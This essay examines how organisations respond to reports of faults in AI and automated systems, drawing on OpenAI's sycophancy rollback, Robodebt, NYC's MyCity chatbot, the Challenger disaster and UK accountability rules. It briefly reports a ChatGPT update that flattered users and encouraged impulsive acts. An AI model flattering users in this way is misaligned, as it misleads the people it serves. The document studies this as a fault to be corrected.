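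The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to contain the worst of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reports that arrived after the launch led to a correction within days, although the testers' earlier reports had not. There were many more reports by then, users were posting their examples in public, and OpenAI could act without postponing a launch.

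In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer volunteers an early trial in some cases, and announce even subtle updates. The statement isn't evidence that OpenAI kept these promises. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how many testers objected, or how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. Without that information, an outsider can't tell how foolish the decision to launch was at the time.

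### Faults that come to seem normal

Managers can more easily discount a fault that has been around for a year than one testers have just found, because the organisation has lived with the older fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

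The cause was an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage these rings, but engineers found such damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, found a plausible explanation and a margin of safety, and classed the risk as acceptable. More flights then came back with damaged rings, and some of the damage was worse. Each safe return seemed to confirm the last decision, and engineers compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which had allowed none.

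On the evening before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged their data. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he could not quantify his concern when asked to. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, and the shuttle, already several days late, took off the next morning. Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. Schedules and budgets influenced what they regarded as normal, but she found no occasion when they knowingly put the launch date ahead of the crew's lives.

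A careful organisation can drift in this way. Suppose the insurer accepts at installation that the model will misplace 2% of claims, and checks the rate every three months. The model passes if the rate is no more than 1.25 times the rate at the last review. It can pass every review while the rate rises to 2.5%, then 3.1%, and after two years almost 12%. If the insurer had set a fixed limit of 4% at the start, the model would have failed the fourth review.

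Vaughan's study of rockets explains one disaster and does not measure how often the pattern occurs, but AI systems may be more prone to it. The rocket's design allowed no damage to the O-rings, whereas everyone who installs a language model expects it to make some mistakes. Almost any single error can therefore seem normal. A manager who has read a hundred reports of invented references may pay less attention to the hundred and first than to the first, although the later report is stronger evidence that something needs fixing.

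### Robodebt

Organisations sometimes carry on despite warnings that are precise, written and correct. This happened with Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Robodebt used a fixed calculation and no machine learning, so anyone could check the sum by hand and its managers could not blame an opaque model. The case is relevant to AI only as evidence of how officials treat reports about an automated system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, made 57 recommendations.

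*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people the inquiry had referred, describes the calculation. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual earnings from tax records, averaged them over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, it inferred that the person had under-reported and asked for evidence to the contrary. Anyone who could not supply it received a demand for repayment.

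The method works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. A hypothetical student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other sixteen on benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The year's earnings average A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation gives A$8,000 of undeclared income for the sixteen fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the department demands A$200 for each of those fortnights, a total of A$3,200 that the student does not owe.

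Officials received warnings about robodebt before the scheme began. In 2014, an assistant director at Human Services had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing, according to *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023). That November, the Department of Social Services, which shared responsibility for the policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, reports. A minute that the minister signed in February 2015 mentioned a possible need to change the law. But the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March omitted both the averaging and the legal obstacle, LSJ reports.

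The proposal had to be ready in time for the budget. The committee approved it on March 25, 41 days after Human Services first sent it to the minister. The measure containing it was one of 51 that the social services portfolio submitted for that year's budget, and a committee with that many proposals is unlikely to notice what one of them leaves out. Officials who wanted to stop for legal advice or a trial would have had to explain why their department was missing the budget deadline.

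By the end of 2016, critics were publicly attacking the averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve how people experienced it. The department reconsidered its rollout but left the averaging in place, which in Argyris's terms was single-loop learning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, also investigated. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme was operating consistently with legislation and policy, and the scheme resumed. The Royal Commission was more critical of the Ombudsman's report, finding that the Ombudsman had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" by abstaining from comment, The Canberra Times reported.

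People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, often won. In 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because Human Services had calculated it by averaging, according to the inquiry's findings as reported by The Canberra Times. In another 114, it accepted averaging in the circumstances, but without considering the relevant law. The department neither appealed against the leading decisions of 2017 nor changed its method. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a key 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable, according to The New Daily (2023).

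A single well-reasoned ruling could be enough to show that the formula was flawed, because the department applied it to everybody. A manager could have argued that people who appeal are not typical, since there were only 545 such rulings, roughly one for every thousand of the about 526,000 people with false and unlawful debts (University of Sydney, 2023). But the tribunal was judging the formula, not estimating how often the department made mistakes. Still, each ruling decided only one person's debt, so a department that handles every loss as a separate case can lose 431 times without anyone senior having to reconsider the formula.

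In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging did not comply with social security law. The government ended the scheme soon afterwards. It stopped raising debts from averages alone, cancelled the existing ones and repaid what it had wrongly recovered.

Normalisation explains only part of this. The Royal Commission's report, as quoted by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia, refers to "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct but did not refer them for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people.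 Warnings about the scheme were therefore discounted in at least two ways. Some officials hid them, and many more seem to have had no occasion to deal with them.

### The cost of admitting that one knows

Accepting even one of the tribunal's arguments about averaging would have cast doubt on every debt calculated the same way. The University of Sydney puts the eventual cost to public revenue at A$1.751 billion. Automated systems generally create this difficulty. When software applies the same faulty rule to everyone, a company that apologises to one customer gives all the others evidence for their own complaints, which it would not do by apologising for one employee's mistake.

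Knowing about a fault can also worsen an organisation's legal position. A company that did not know may have been careless, but one that has written "we know that this happens" and carried on looks reckless. Lawyers may therefore advise staff to be careful about what they put in writing, which is sound advice for an individual lawsuit but makes faults harder to correct. In-house lawyers at the two Australian departments often left their advice in draft and failed to make sure that senior officials saw it, a practice that the Royal Commission found alarming, according to Lawyers Weekly. Whatever the motive, a senior official who has seen only a draft, or nothing, can say that the question was never settled.

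A company can admit that its system was at fault and still refuse to compensate the person affected, as Air Canada did. Its website chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, contrary to the airline's policy. Popchanovska and colleagues recount from press reports that an airline representative admitted the chatbot had been misleading and noted the problem so that the company could update it. But the airline refused the refund, and argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. Air Canada may have been willing to promise a repair but not a refund because a refund would have conceded liability.

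### What companies say in public

The largest count of how often organisations deny that anything is wrong with their AI systems comes from Popchanovska and colleagues, who collected 9,705 incident entries. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract every response mentioned in each entry's news article, then give the entry up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response. They built the list by extending an MIT classification of ways to reduce AI risk, which had no category for denial.

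Two of the labels cover restrictions, one on the system itself, such as disabling a feature or withdrawing a model, and the other on its use in a particular country, sector or context. The denial label applies when an organisation publicly rejects responsibility, denies the harm or declines to act. It also covers avoidance, meaning silence, long delay or concealment of a known harm.

| Database | Entries collected | Entries classified | Labels assigned | Share of labels for denial | Approximate number of denial labels | Entries with an investigation label |
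|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,200 | 1,127 | 4,218 | 0.9% | 38 | 42.8% |
| AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies | 1,478 | 1,218 | 4,500 | 1.2% | 54 | 32.8% |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 7,027 | 4,548 | 15,276 | 1.3% | 199 | 30.1% |

The approximate numbers come from multiplying the number of labels by the rounded shares, so they add up to slightly more than the true total of 288. Denial appears in 3.3% to 4.4% of the classified entries, depending on the database, and at least one restriction label appears in 19.5% to 25.2%. Investigation is the most common response in all three databases.

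Restrictions were about five times as common as denials, but this is less encouraging than it looks because the counts come from unverified press reports, which cannot show that a response worked. Journalists are also more likely to write about a company that denies a fault than about one that never replies, so the researchers think their figure for denial and avoidance is too low. They dropped 2,803 entries from the count because the model found no response in the article. Some of those articles described no AI incident, but others may have described incidents that nobody acted on.

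The labels are noisy too. One entry, about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as the murderer of his sons, received a restriction label because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended a different product. Two entries about the news site CNET received no restriction label, although its owner had temporarily paused AI-written articles. When two people checked 300 entries, at least one of them applied the denial label to 42, but both applied it to only 20. Across all labels, GPT-5-mini's labels matched each person's at least as well as the two people's matched each other, so the disagreement has more to do with the task than with the model. With labels this noisy, a difference between 0.9% and 1.3% means little.

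The figures suggest that managers seldom discount a report by publicly denying it. Announcing an investigation is more comfortable, because a manager can do it without deciding anything, and the system can keep running. Investigations are often necessary, as Anthropic's were. But in Australia, Human Services brought in PricewaterhouseCoopers consultants in early 2017 to help with operational problems, while the Ombudsman was also investigating, and two years later the department was still averaging incomes.

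A company can also deny fault and still act. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in 2023, the company disabled ChatGPT there while maintaining that it complied with European privacy law. This served users in Italy better than fully admitting fault and leaving the service unchanged would have.

### When the manager is right

A manager's job includes overruling some reports, because reports conflict and some ask for changes that would hurt more people than they help. If OpenAI had done what most of the users who rated the flattering model wanted, it would have kept that model. The people who report may also differ from those who don't, and a manager is often the only person who can see both groups.

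Consider the launch decision again from the manager's side, with invented numbers. Suppose that one update in twenty has a serious fault of behaviour, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, testers will then be uneasy about 30 faulty ones and 190 sound ones. The chance that an update is faulty, given that testers are uneasy, is

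30 ÷ (30 + 190) ≈ 14%

A manager who launches despite testers' warnings will be right roughly six times out of seven. After a few such successes, the testers will have a reputation for worrying too much.

Being right most of the time does not justify the policy. Delaying all 220 updates would prevent 30 bad launches, so delaying is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than about seven times as much harm as a delay. That seems easily true when the delay is a week and the model encourages impulsive acts in some of its many millions of users, but probably not when the problem is a slightly duller writing style. The manager also has to count harm to people outside the company, which a business case can easily omit.

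Good test results should change the calculation only if they would have looked different had the testers been right. OpenAI's reasoning overlooked this. If flattering updates and sound ones are equally likely to do well in an A/B test, the chance of this fault stays at 14% after a good result. If users enjoy flattery, so that 90% of flattering updates do well compared with 70% of sound ones, a good result raises that chance to about 17%. The head of claims at the insurer has made the same mistake. Average payment times would have fallen whether or not the model was delaying scanned letters, so the chart is not evidence against the clerk's report.

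### A written reason for doing nothing

When a complaint doesn't change a system, outsiders can't tell whether managers considered and rejected it or forgot it, unless someone recorded the decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme applied this idea to legal advice. It recommended that within three months of receiving draft advice, a department should either have it finalised or record its decision not to, with reasons. It also called for a system to bring significant tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials, and a process for managers to review and respond to feedback from frontline staff. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some of them only in principle.

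When a manager decides to leave an AI system alone after a report, a useful record of that decision can fit on half a page. It should include the original report, who made the decision and when, the reason for it, and the evidence for that reason. It should also state what would change the decision and when someone will review it. These last two items are the hardest to invent afterwards, and they help prevent managers from coming to accept bad results as normal, because they set a limit before the next one arrives. "We take all feedback seriously" provides none of this information. "Too few cases to matter" would be an adequate reason if the manager added how many cases there were, how many would be too many, and how anyone would find out.

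Before the launch, OpenAI's managers could have written down that testers found the tone slightly off, that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, and that they were giving the users' preference more weight. Somebody might then have asked whether the A/B test could detect what was bothering the testers. This is speculation, but asking would have taken little effort, and someone could have asked without having thought of sycophancy.

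Such a record will sometimes give the other side evidence in a lawsuit, as managers who fear being sued will object. But avoiding a formal decision leaves other evidence. The Australian government had to produce more than 958,000 documents for the Royal Commission, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A company that can show what it knew, what it weighed and when it planned to revisit the issue may also be better placed than one that can show only an unopened form. A record will not make a bad reason look better, and it is uncertain how courts would treat such records in cases about AI.

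Records can also be misleading. When the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt, officials handed over the 2014 legal advice and said it concerned a different proposal. According to Royal Commission findings quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, that explanation was false, and officials deliberately withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have exposed it. For this reason, the original report and its examples belong in the file along with any manager's summary.

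At the insurer, the head of claims might write that scanned letters will stay in the slow queue until April, when the supplier is due to deliver better text recognition. Until then, a clerk will check the queue every Friday and pull out the small, simple claims. If the clerk finds more than twenty in a week, the company will stop using the model for letters. The clerk who filed the form may still disagree, but can now count the claims and check whether they exceed the limit. The space for a name could be harder to fill in, because the claims department uses the model, the IT department installed it, and neither is sure which of them may switch it off.

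## Giving one named person responsibility for a fault

The insurer has trouble filling in the name because the one space covers three jobs. Someone has to answer for the model, which means following the clerk's report until it is settled and telling anyone who asks how far it has got. Someone has to make the repair, and someone needs the right to decide whether the model changes, carries on or stops. Organisations often merge these jobs under a word like "owner", and then two departments can each believe the other is the owner. Here the *accountable owner* is the one named person who must answer for what happens to a system or a reported fault, whoever makes the repair or decides what happens to the model.

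In a small firm, one person may do all three jobs. Larger organisations have good reason to split them, because the engineer who can improve the reading of scanned letters knows little about which claims are urgent. The split does no harm as long as someone holds each job and these people know about one another. The table gives invented examples of how the clerk's report could stall if either condition fails.

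| Who answers | Who repairs | Who may decide | What happens to the clerk's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Supplier | Head of claims | The supplier waits for instructions, and the head of claims never hears that any are needed |
| Head of claims | Nobody, since the contract covers only breakdowns | Head of claims | The head of claims orders a repair that no engineer has the job of making |
| Head of claims | IT department | Nobody below the board | A fix is ready but waits for the board's next meeting |
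| IT department | Supplier | Head of claims | IT forwards the form, the supplier asks for a decision, and the head of claims assumes that IT is dealing with it |

The last case is the hardest to notice because every role is filled and each person has an email proving that they did their part.

Naming one person, and not a team, matters because people who could all act may each leave it to the others. In the *volunteer's dilemma*, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, each of n people gains v if at least one of them acts, but anyone who acts pays a cost c. If two or more people cannot agree on who should go, and all of them reason alike, the chance that nobody acts is

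(c ÷ v)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

Suppose the effort of chasing a report is a quarter as large as the benefit each person would get from seeing it settled. One person alone would always chase it. In the model, nobody chases it about 6% of the time with two people, 12.5% with three, and about 21% with ten. Unlike the people in the model, real colleagues can talk to one another and agree who will chase a report, and naming an owner settles this in advance.

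### Senior managers on the hospital floor

The closest thing to an experiment on this question was done in American hospitals and did not involve AI. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested a programme in which senior managers visited patient care areas, asked staff about dangers to patients and worked with them on solutions. Many hospitals in the US and the UK had already adopted such programmes, largely because one health system had succeeded with them.

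The researchers randomly selected 92 hospitals, balanced by size and region, then randomly chose 24 of them to run the programme for 18 months from January 2005. In each round, senior managers such as the chief executive and chief nursing officer each spent between half an hour and two hours watching the work in one area, for example intensive care. Half the areas also held an open meeting where staff could raise safety concerns. Managers and some frontline staff then met to decide what to do about each problem and who would handle it. A round took about three months, after which the managers moved to another area.

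The areas logged 1,245 problems. On average, an area found 19 and acted on 11. Before and after the programme, nurses rated their agreement that quality and safety were improving, on a scale from one to five. Their average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 programme areas, a drop that could be due to chance, and stayed at 3.8 in 138 similar areas of the control hospitals. After adjusting for factors such as hospital size and a low starting score, Tucker and Singer found that the programme areas did worse by 0.17 points, a statistically significant difference.

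The researchers suspect that managers raised hopes and then disappointed them. In one emergency department, a manager had staff spend an entire safety meeting ranking the problems, which left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of them. At another hospital, a committee had to validate each problem before anyone could start work on it, so the people who had heard the complaint could not decide whether to act. The safety officer there said that unresolved problems became "a bone of contention" once the programme had made staff more aware of them. Tucker said in the Harvard School of Public Health's *'Management by Walking Around' programs in hospitals may do more harm* (2014) that the programme can backfire if managers fail to meet the expectations it raises.

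Some areas did much better than the average, and they tended to be the ones that had made top executives responsible for more of the problems. Across 58 programme areas, the coefficient for the share of problems assigned to senior managers was 0.79, with a standard error of 0.32. The text of the paper reads this as the gain from raising that share by one standard deviation, or 23 percentage points. That looks like a slip. The paper's own summary has a similar variable, the share of problems addressed, running from 0 to 1. If the share assigned to senior managers does too, then 0.79 is the difference between areas that gave senior managers none of the problems and areas that gave them all, and 23 percentage points go with a gain of

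0.23 × 0.79 ≈ 0.18

points. The smaller figure also fits better with the other results. The change in nurses' ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.67, and the whole model explains about a tenth of the variation, which would make little sense if an ordinary difference in one variable moved the rating by 0.79. Allowing for the standard error, the gain could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.34 points. At 0.18 it would be about as large as the average loss from the programme.

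Even this modest gain may not have come from assigning problems to senior managers. The researchers chose the hospitals at random, but each hospital chose which problems to give to senior managers. Executives who take responsibility for problems may run better hospitals, or may prefer problems they already have the money to fix. Tucker and Singer think that ownership helped because it led to action. In the same analysis, though, the share of problems that an area had resolved showed no clear link with the nurses' ratings (0.12, with a standard error of 0.33). This counts somewhat against their explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule it out.

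The outcome is also only the nurses' opinion. Hospitals refused to share their data on safety incidents, and the researchers found no significant relationship when they tried public data released later, such as deaths and readmissions. Nurses are well placed to notice whether their ward is improving, but they may also rate it higher because a senior person took an interest.

The study's finding is about the owner's rank, and it doesn't test whether one owner is better than two. In a sample of the form that hospitals filled in, the laboratory director and the chief nursing officer shared responsibility for getting glucose meters to diabetic patients, and the researchers counted this as assigned to a senior manager. Senior managers control money, can give staff time away from patients to work on a repair, and can get another department to change how it works. A junior employee who is the only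 person named on a form has none of these advantages.

The researchers also looked at which problems to tackle first, using the 24 areas that had scored their problems. Areas did better when a larger share of the problems they solved were easy, while solving the problems with the highest scores for severity and frequency made no clear difference. An owner can probably earn some trust with a few quick repairs. But 24 areas in eight hospitals are weak evidence for a general rule of fixing easy problems first, and that rule would be a bad one for an AI system whose hardest fault to fix is also its most dangerous.

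Four of the 24 hospitals failed to complete the programme, two of them after heavy turnover among senior managers. If the person responsible for a fault leaves, the responsibility may lapse unless a successor has been named.

### Who could have switched off New York's chatbot

The chief nursing officer in Tucker and Singer's sample form could get carts bought for a ward. An organisation that buys an AI system can seldom order a repair so easily, because several organisations have helped make the system before anyone is assigned to fix a fault. A vendor may come between the developer and the deployer, hosting the model or building a product around it. A wrong answer can originate with any of the three, and a contract may make each company responsible only for its own part.

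Several organisations contributed to New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to help business owners with the city's rules. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) built it with its own staff and contractors, using Microsoft's cloud service and OpenAI's GPT models. Nuvalence, a consultancy, described itself as a partner of the city's small-business department on the tool. In March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was giving unlawful advice, for instance that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

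| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | The chatbot goes online | Mayor Eric Adams's administration |
| March 29, 2024 | The first report of unlawful advice appears | The Markup and THE CITY |
| April 2, 2024 | Adams confirms that the chatbot will stay online, now with stronger disclaimers | Adams |
| Summer 2024 | GPT-4 replaces GPT-3.5 | OTI |
| March 2025 | The chatbot starts covering city services in general | OTI |
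| December 30, 2025 | An audit finds that answers are still inaccurate and inconsistent | City Comptroller |
| Late January 2026 | The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announces that the chatbot will go | Mamdani |
| By February 4, 2026 | The city takes it down | Mamdani's administration |

New York City's chatbot stayed up for about 22 months after the first press report, although Mayor Adams could have withdrawn it. *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (The Markup, 2024) reports that he gave the journalists' findings to "the team" and told them to fix the problems. *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) quotes his view that only fearful people run away from a technology when it goes wrong. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation maintained the chatbot, so its staff presumably had the technical means to turn it off. The public record does not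 show whether anyone below the mayor was allowed to do so, or whether Microsoft could have cut off the service. Microsoft told Offenhartz that it was working with city employees to make the answers accurate.

It is less clear who was responsible for the chatbot. At a City Council hearing in September 2024, the chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, testified that "a number of people within OTI" had led and overseen it, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). When a council member asked when the new model had arrived, Fraser deferred to an associate commissioner, who deferred to somebody else. Forgetting a date at a hearing proves little, but the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a similar problem with a later written request. The auditors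 asked for a list of project managers with their defined roles and got only generic job descriptions, which did not include managing long-term goals.

That request covered the whole MyCity programme, which had cost more than $100 million and involved about 50 vendors. OTI rejected the audit's findings on project management. The evidence shows that OTI did not give the auditors a list of named managers with defined duties, but it does not show that the chatbot had no owner.

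The city changed the model, improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. By the summer of 2025 OTI was producing weekly performance reports, which it later said showed more than 95% accuracy. The auditors recalculated the August figures using the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also found that 50 of the 70 user ratings from July and August were negative. OTI told them it had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta testing, which meant nobody had to decide whether it had passed.

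The decision to end the chatbot came from outside this process. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the journalists' reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani, the new mayor, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, in a city with a $12 billion budget gap. The decision must have been easier because he had not launched the chatbot and could blame his predecessor for it.

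The case is weak evidence that a named owner would have helped, because Mayor Adams knew about the fault within days, had the power to withdraw the chatbot and preferred to keep it. A named owner inside OTI might have set a deadline for improving the answers, or might have agreed with Adams that the chatbot should stay available.

New York has since tried to create an owner by law. The City Council required an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the algorithmic tools that city agencies use and set up a process for public complaints and corrective action. The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026 and budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

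There are few independent figures on how many organisations name an owner for each AI system. Public registers could supply some if they included a field for the owner's name. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the register from the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation, covers 86 tools at 19 agencies. Its entries for the child welfare agency, some for models that predict harm to children, list the department and the vendor but no responsible person.

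### Naming managers by law

The UK financial sector has more experience with making named people responsible. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", it wrote. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed for banks in 2016 and applied in full to insurers from December 2018. Every senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps to fulfil them, and each firm must map who is responsible for what. The regime prescribes 21 responsibilities, each of which should go to one individual, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2023).

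The Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps run the regime, surveyed firms and senior managers for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Among those who responded, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. The authority advises caution because it regulates the firms it surveyed. About 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Supervisors now often ask a firm which senior manager will deal with a particular risk, a question nobody at the invented insurer can answer.

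A survey of bank employees by the independent Banking Standards Board is more useful, because employees had less reason to please the regulator. In 2016, 58% agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and the share rose to 66% by 2019. But the survey had come to include a wider range of staff, and there was no comparison group of banks outside the regime, so the increase may have other causes.

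Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules. The regulator received 16 such notices in about four and a half years, for about 7,850 senior posts. This may be because senior managers behaved well or because firms were slow to discipline them. The regulator calls the number modest and does not claim to know what the right number would be.

Later research relies mostly on interviews. In *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025), people who had worked with the regime said that documentation and accountability had improved, but they disagreed about its effect on culture. They also remembered a burst of effort in 2016, after which the regulators' attention moved elsewhere. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* warns that if firms see enforcement as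 rigid, they may end up ticking boxes and mistake compliance for a sound culture. None of these studies measured whether firms correct reported faults any sooner, so the regime is better evidence that a law can get responsible people named than that naming them helps.

How the regime applies to AI is still being worked out. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority, the other regulator involved, to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The authority's own Mills Review of AI in retail finance leaves the regime unchanged, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, but that law firm expects the regulators to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. In July, a bill to remove some of the regime's more prescriptive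 requirements was before the House of Lords, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

### When the owner becomes the scapegoat

An organisation can also name an owner so that it has somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a similar danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what it did. This protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions, and much of the public blame fell on them.

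Elish was writing mainly about operators, but her argument also applies fairly well to owners. Suppose the insurer names a team leader in the claims department as the owner, but the team leader cannot switch the model off, pay for a repair or give the supplier orders. If a newspaper finds the delayed claims, the company can name the team leader, and nobody has to ask why the board approved a model that cannot read letters. Naming an owner could even make correction less likely. A person who expects to be blamed for every open report has a reason to close reports early or discourage new ones, much as the workers in Drupsteen and Hasle's study kept quiet to protect their firm's accident rate.

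One case under the British regime tests this objection, although it concerned an ordinary IT project. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its systems to a new platform in 2018, and the move went badly. In December 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. The Bank of England later announced that the Prudential Regulation Authority had fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its outsourcing properly.

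Abarca does not fit Elish's description very well. He was responsible for the bank's most important supplier relationship and had earlier run an IT company in the same banking group, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The rule also required him only to take reasonable steps, not to ensure that the migration succeeded. The bank paid almost 600 times as much as he did, so his fine did not replace the company's. The fines may have made other executives more careful with their suppliers, but they came more than four years after the failure, too late to help customers who couldn't get into their accounts in 2018.

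The usual reply to Elish's objection is that owners must have power over whatever they answer for. The organisation should be able to say what the owner could have done about each of these things. If the owner could only have asked someone else to act, either that person should answer for it or the owner should be given the power. The idea of reasonable steps also helps, because it means judging people on what they knew and could do. An owner who recommended a pause in writing and was overruled has done the job, and the manager who overruled them should answer for what followed.

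Giving one named person responsibility for a fault works well inside one organisation and less well across several. An insurer, for example, can give the fault's owner complete control over how it uses the model, but no control over how the developer trains it. The insurer can fairly hold the owner responsible for containing the fault, helping affected customers and pressing the developer for a repair, but not for the repair. The contract needs to name someone at the developer who is responsible for the repair and set a date for it. The same problem arises when AI agents pass work to one another, because each agent may have an owner while nobody is responsible for the link between them.

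Giving the person responsible for a fault the power to correct it does not guarantee that they will, as Adams showed when he kept the chatbot. They can still misjudge the fault or care more about the project's reputation. At the insurer, the head of claims is the obvious owner because they are senior enough to get things done, but they also want to extend the model to car claims in March. A manager from another department would have less to lose by admitting the fault but would know less about claims. The company might reasonably keep the head of claims as owner and have somebody else review the decision to leave the model running.

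The form lists the head of claims as the person responsible, along with a deputy to cover holidays and a named engineer at the supplier. It also gives the limit at which the company must stop using the model for letters. Someone in the IT department has written beside it in pencil, asking whether the head of claims can order that alone or whether the finance director, who signed the contract, has to agree.

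## The power to pause, restrict or withdraw a system

The pencilled question on the insurer's form will matter on the first Friday when the clerk counts twenty-one misplaced claims. The head of claims can take letters away from the model that afternoon if no one else has to approve it. But if the finance director has to agree and is on holiday, the letters stay in the slow queue for another week, even though everyone involved knows the company has passed its own limit.

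The head of claims would need *rollback authority*, the recognised right to order a rollback, restriction or pause without further approval. This right is separate from the technical ability to carry out the order. An engineer with the password may be able to switch off a model but could be disciplined for doing so, and a director who has the authority may not know how to do it.

### From a warning label to withdrawal

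The mildest action is to add a *warning label* about possible errors in the output and leave the system running as before. A *restriction* switches off one function, user group or setting while the rest of the system runs. A *rollback* returns the system to an earlier version or configuration. A *pause* takes the whole system out of use for a time, and a *withdrawal* takes it out with no plan to bring it back. The table shows one suggested way a deployer such as the insurer could allocate these powers, though no law prescribes it.

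| Action | Who can hold the power | Evidence that should be enough | How long it lasts | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | The team that runs the system | One credible report | Until the repair, with a review within weeks | The accountable owner |
| Restriction | A front-line supervisor, or the owner | A few examples that a second person has checked, or one report of serious harm | Days, then someone must renew it or end it | The owner, after a check of the affected cases |
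| Rollback | The engineer on duty, at whichever company runs the model | A fault that began soon after a change, even without proof of the cause | Until a repaired version passes its tests | The engineer and the owner together |
| Pause | The owner or a deputy | Serious harm under way, or a probable fault that nobody can confine to one function | Hours to weeks, with a daily review | The owner and a manager from outside the project |
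| Withdrawal | The board, the developer or a regulator | Repeated failed repairs, or more harm than benefit even when the system works as planned | Indefinitely | Whoever approves new systems, after a fresh assessment |

A label helps only people who see it and can check the answer. Stronger disclaimers on New York's MyCity chatbot did not stop it from giving inaccurate answers. A label would not help the insurer's customers whose claims are in the slow queue, because they never see the model.

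More people should be able to stop a system than to restart it. People notice a mistaken stop within hours because work piles up and somebody complains. A mistaken restart is harder to notice, because the harm resumes quietly and those who reported it the first time may not bother to report it again. Whoever restarts the system should therefore have seen evidence that the fault is gone, and ideally should not be the person who most wants the system back.

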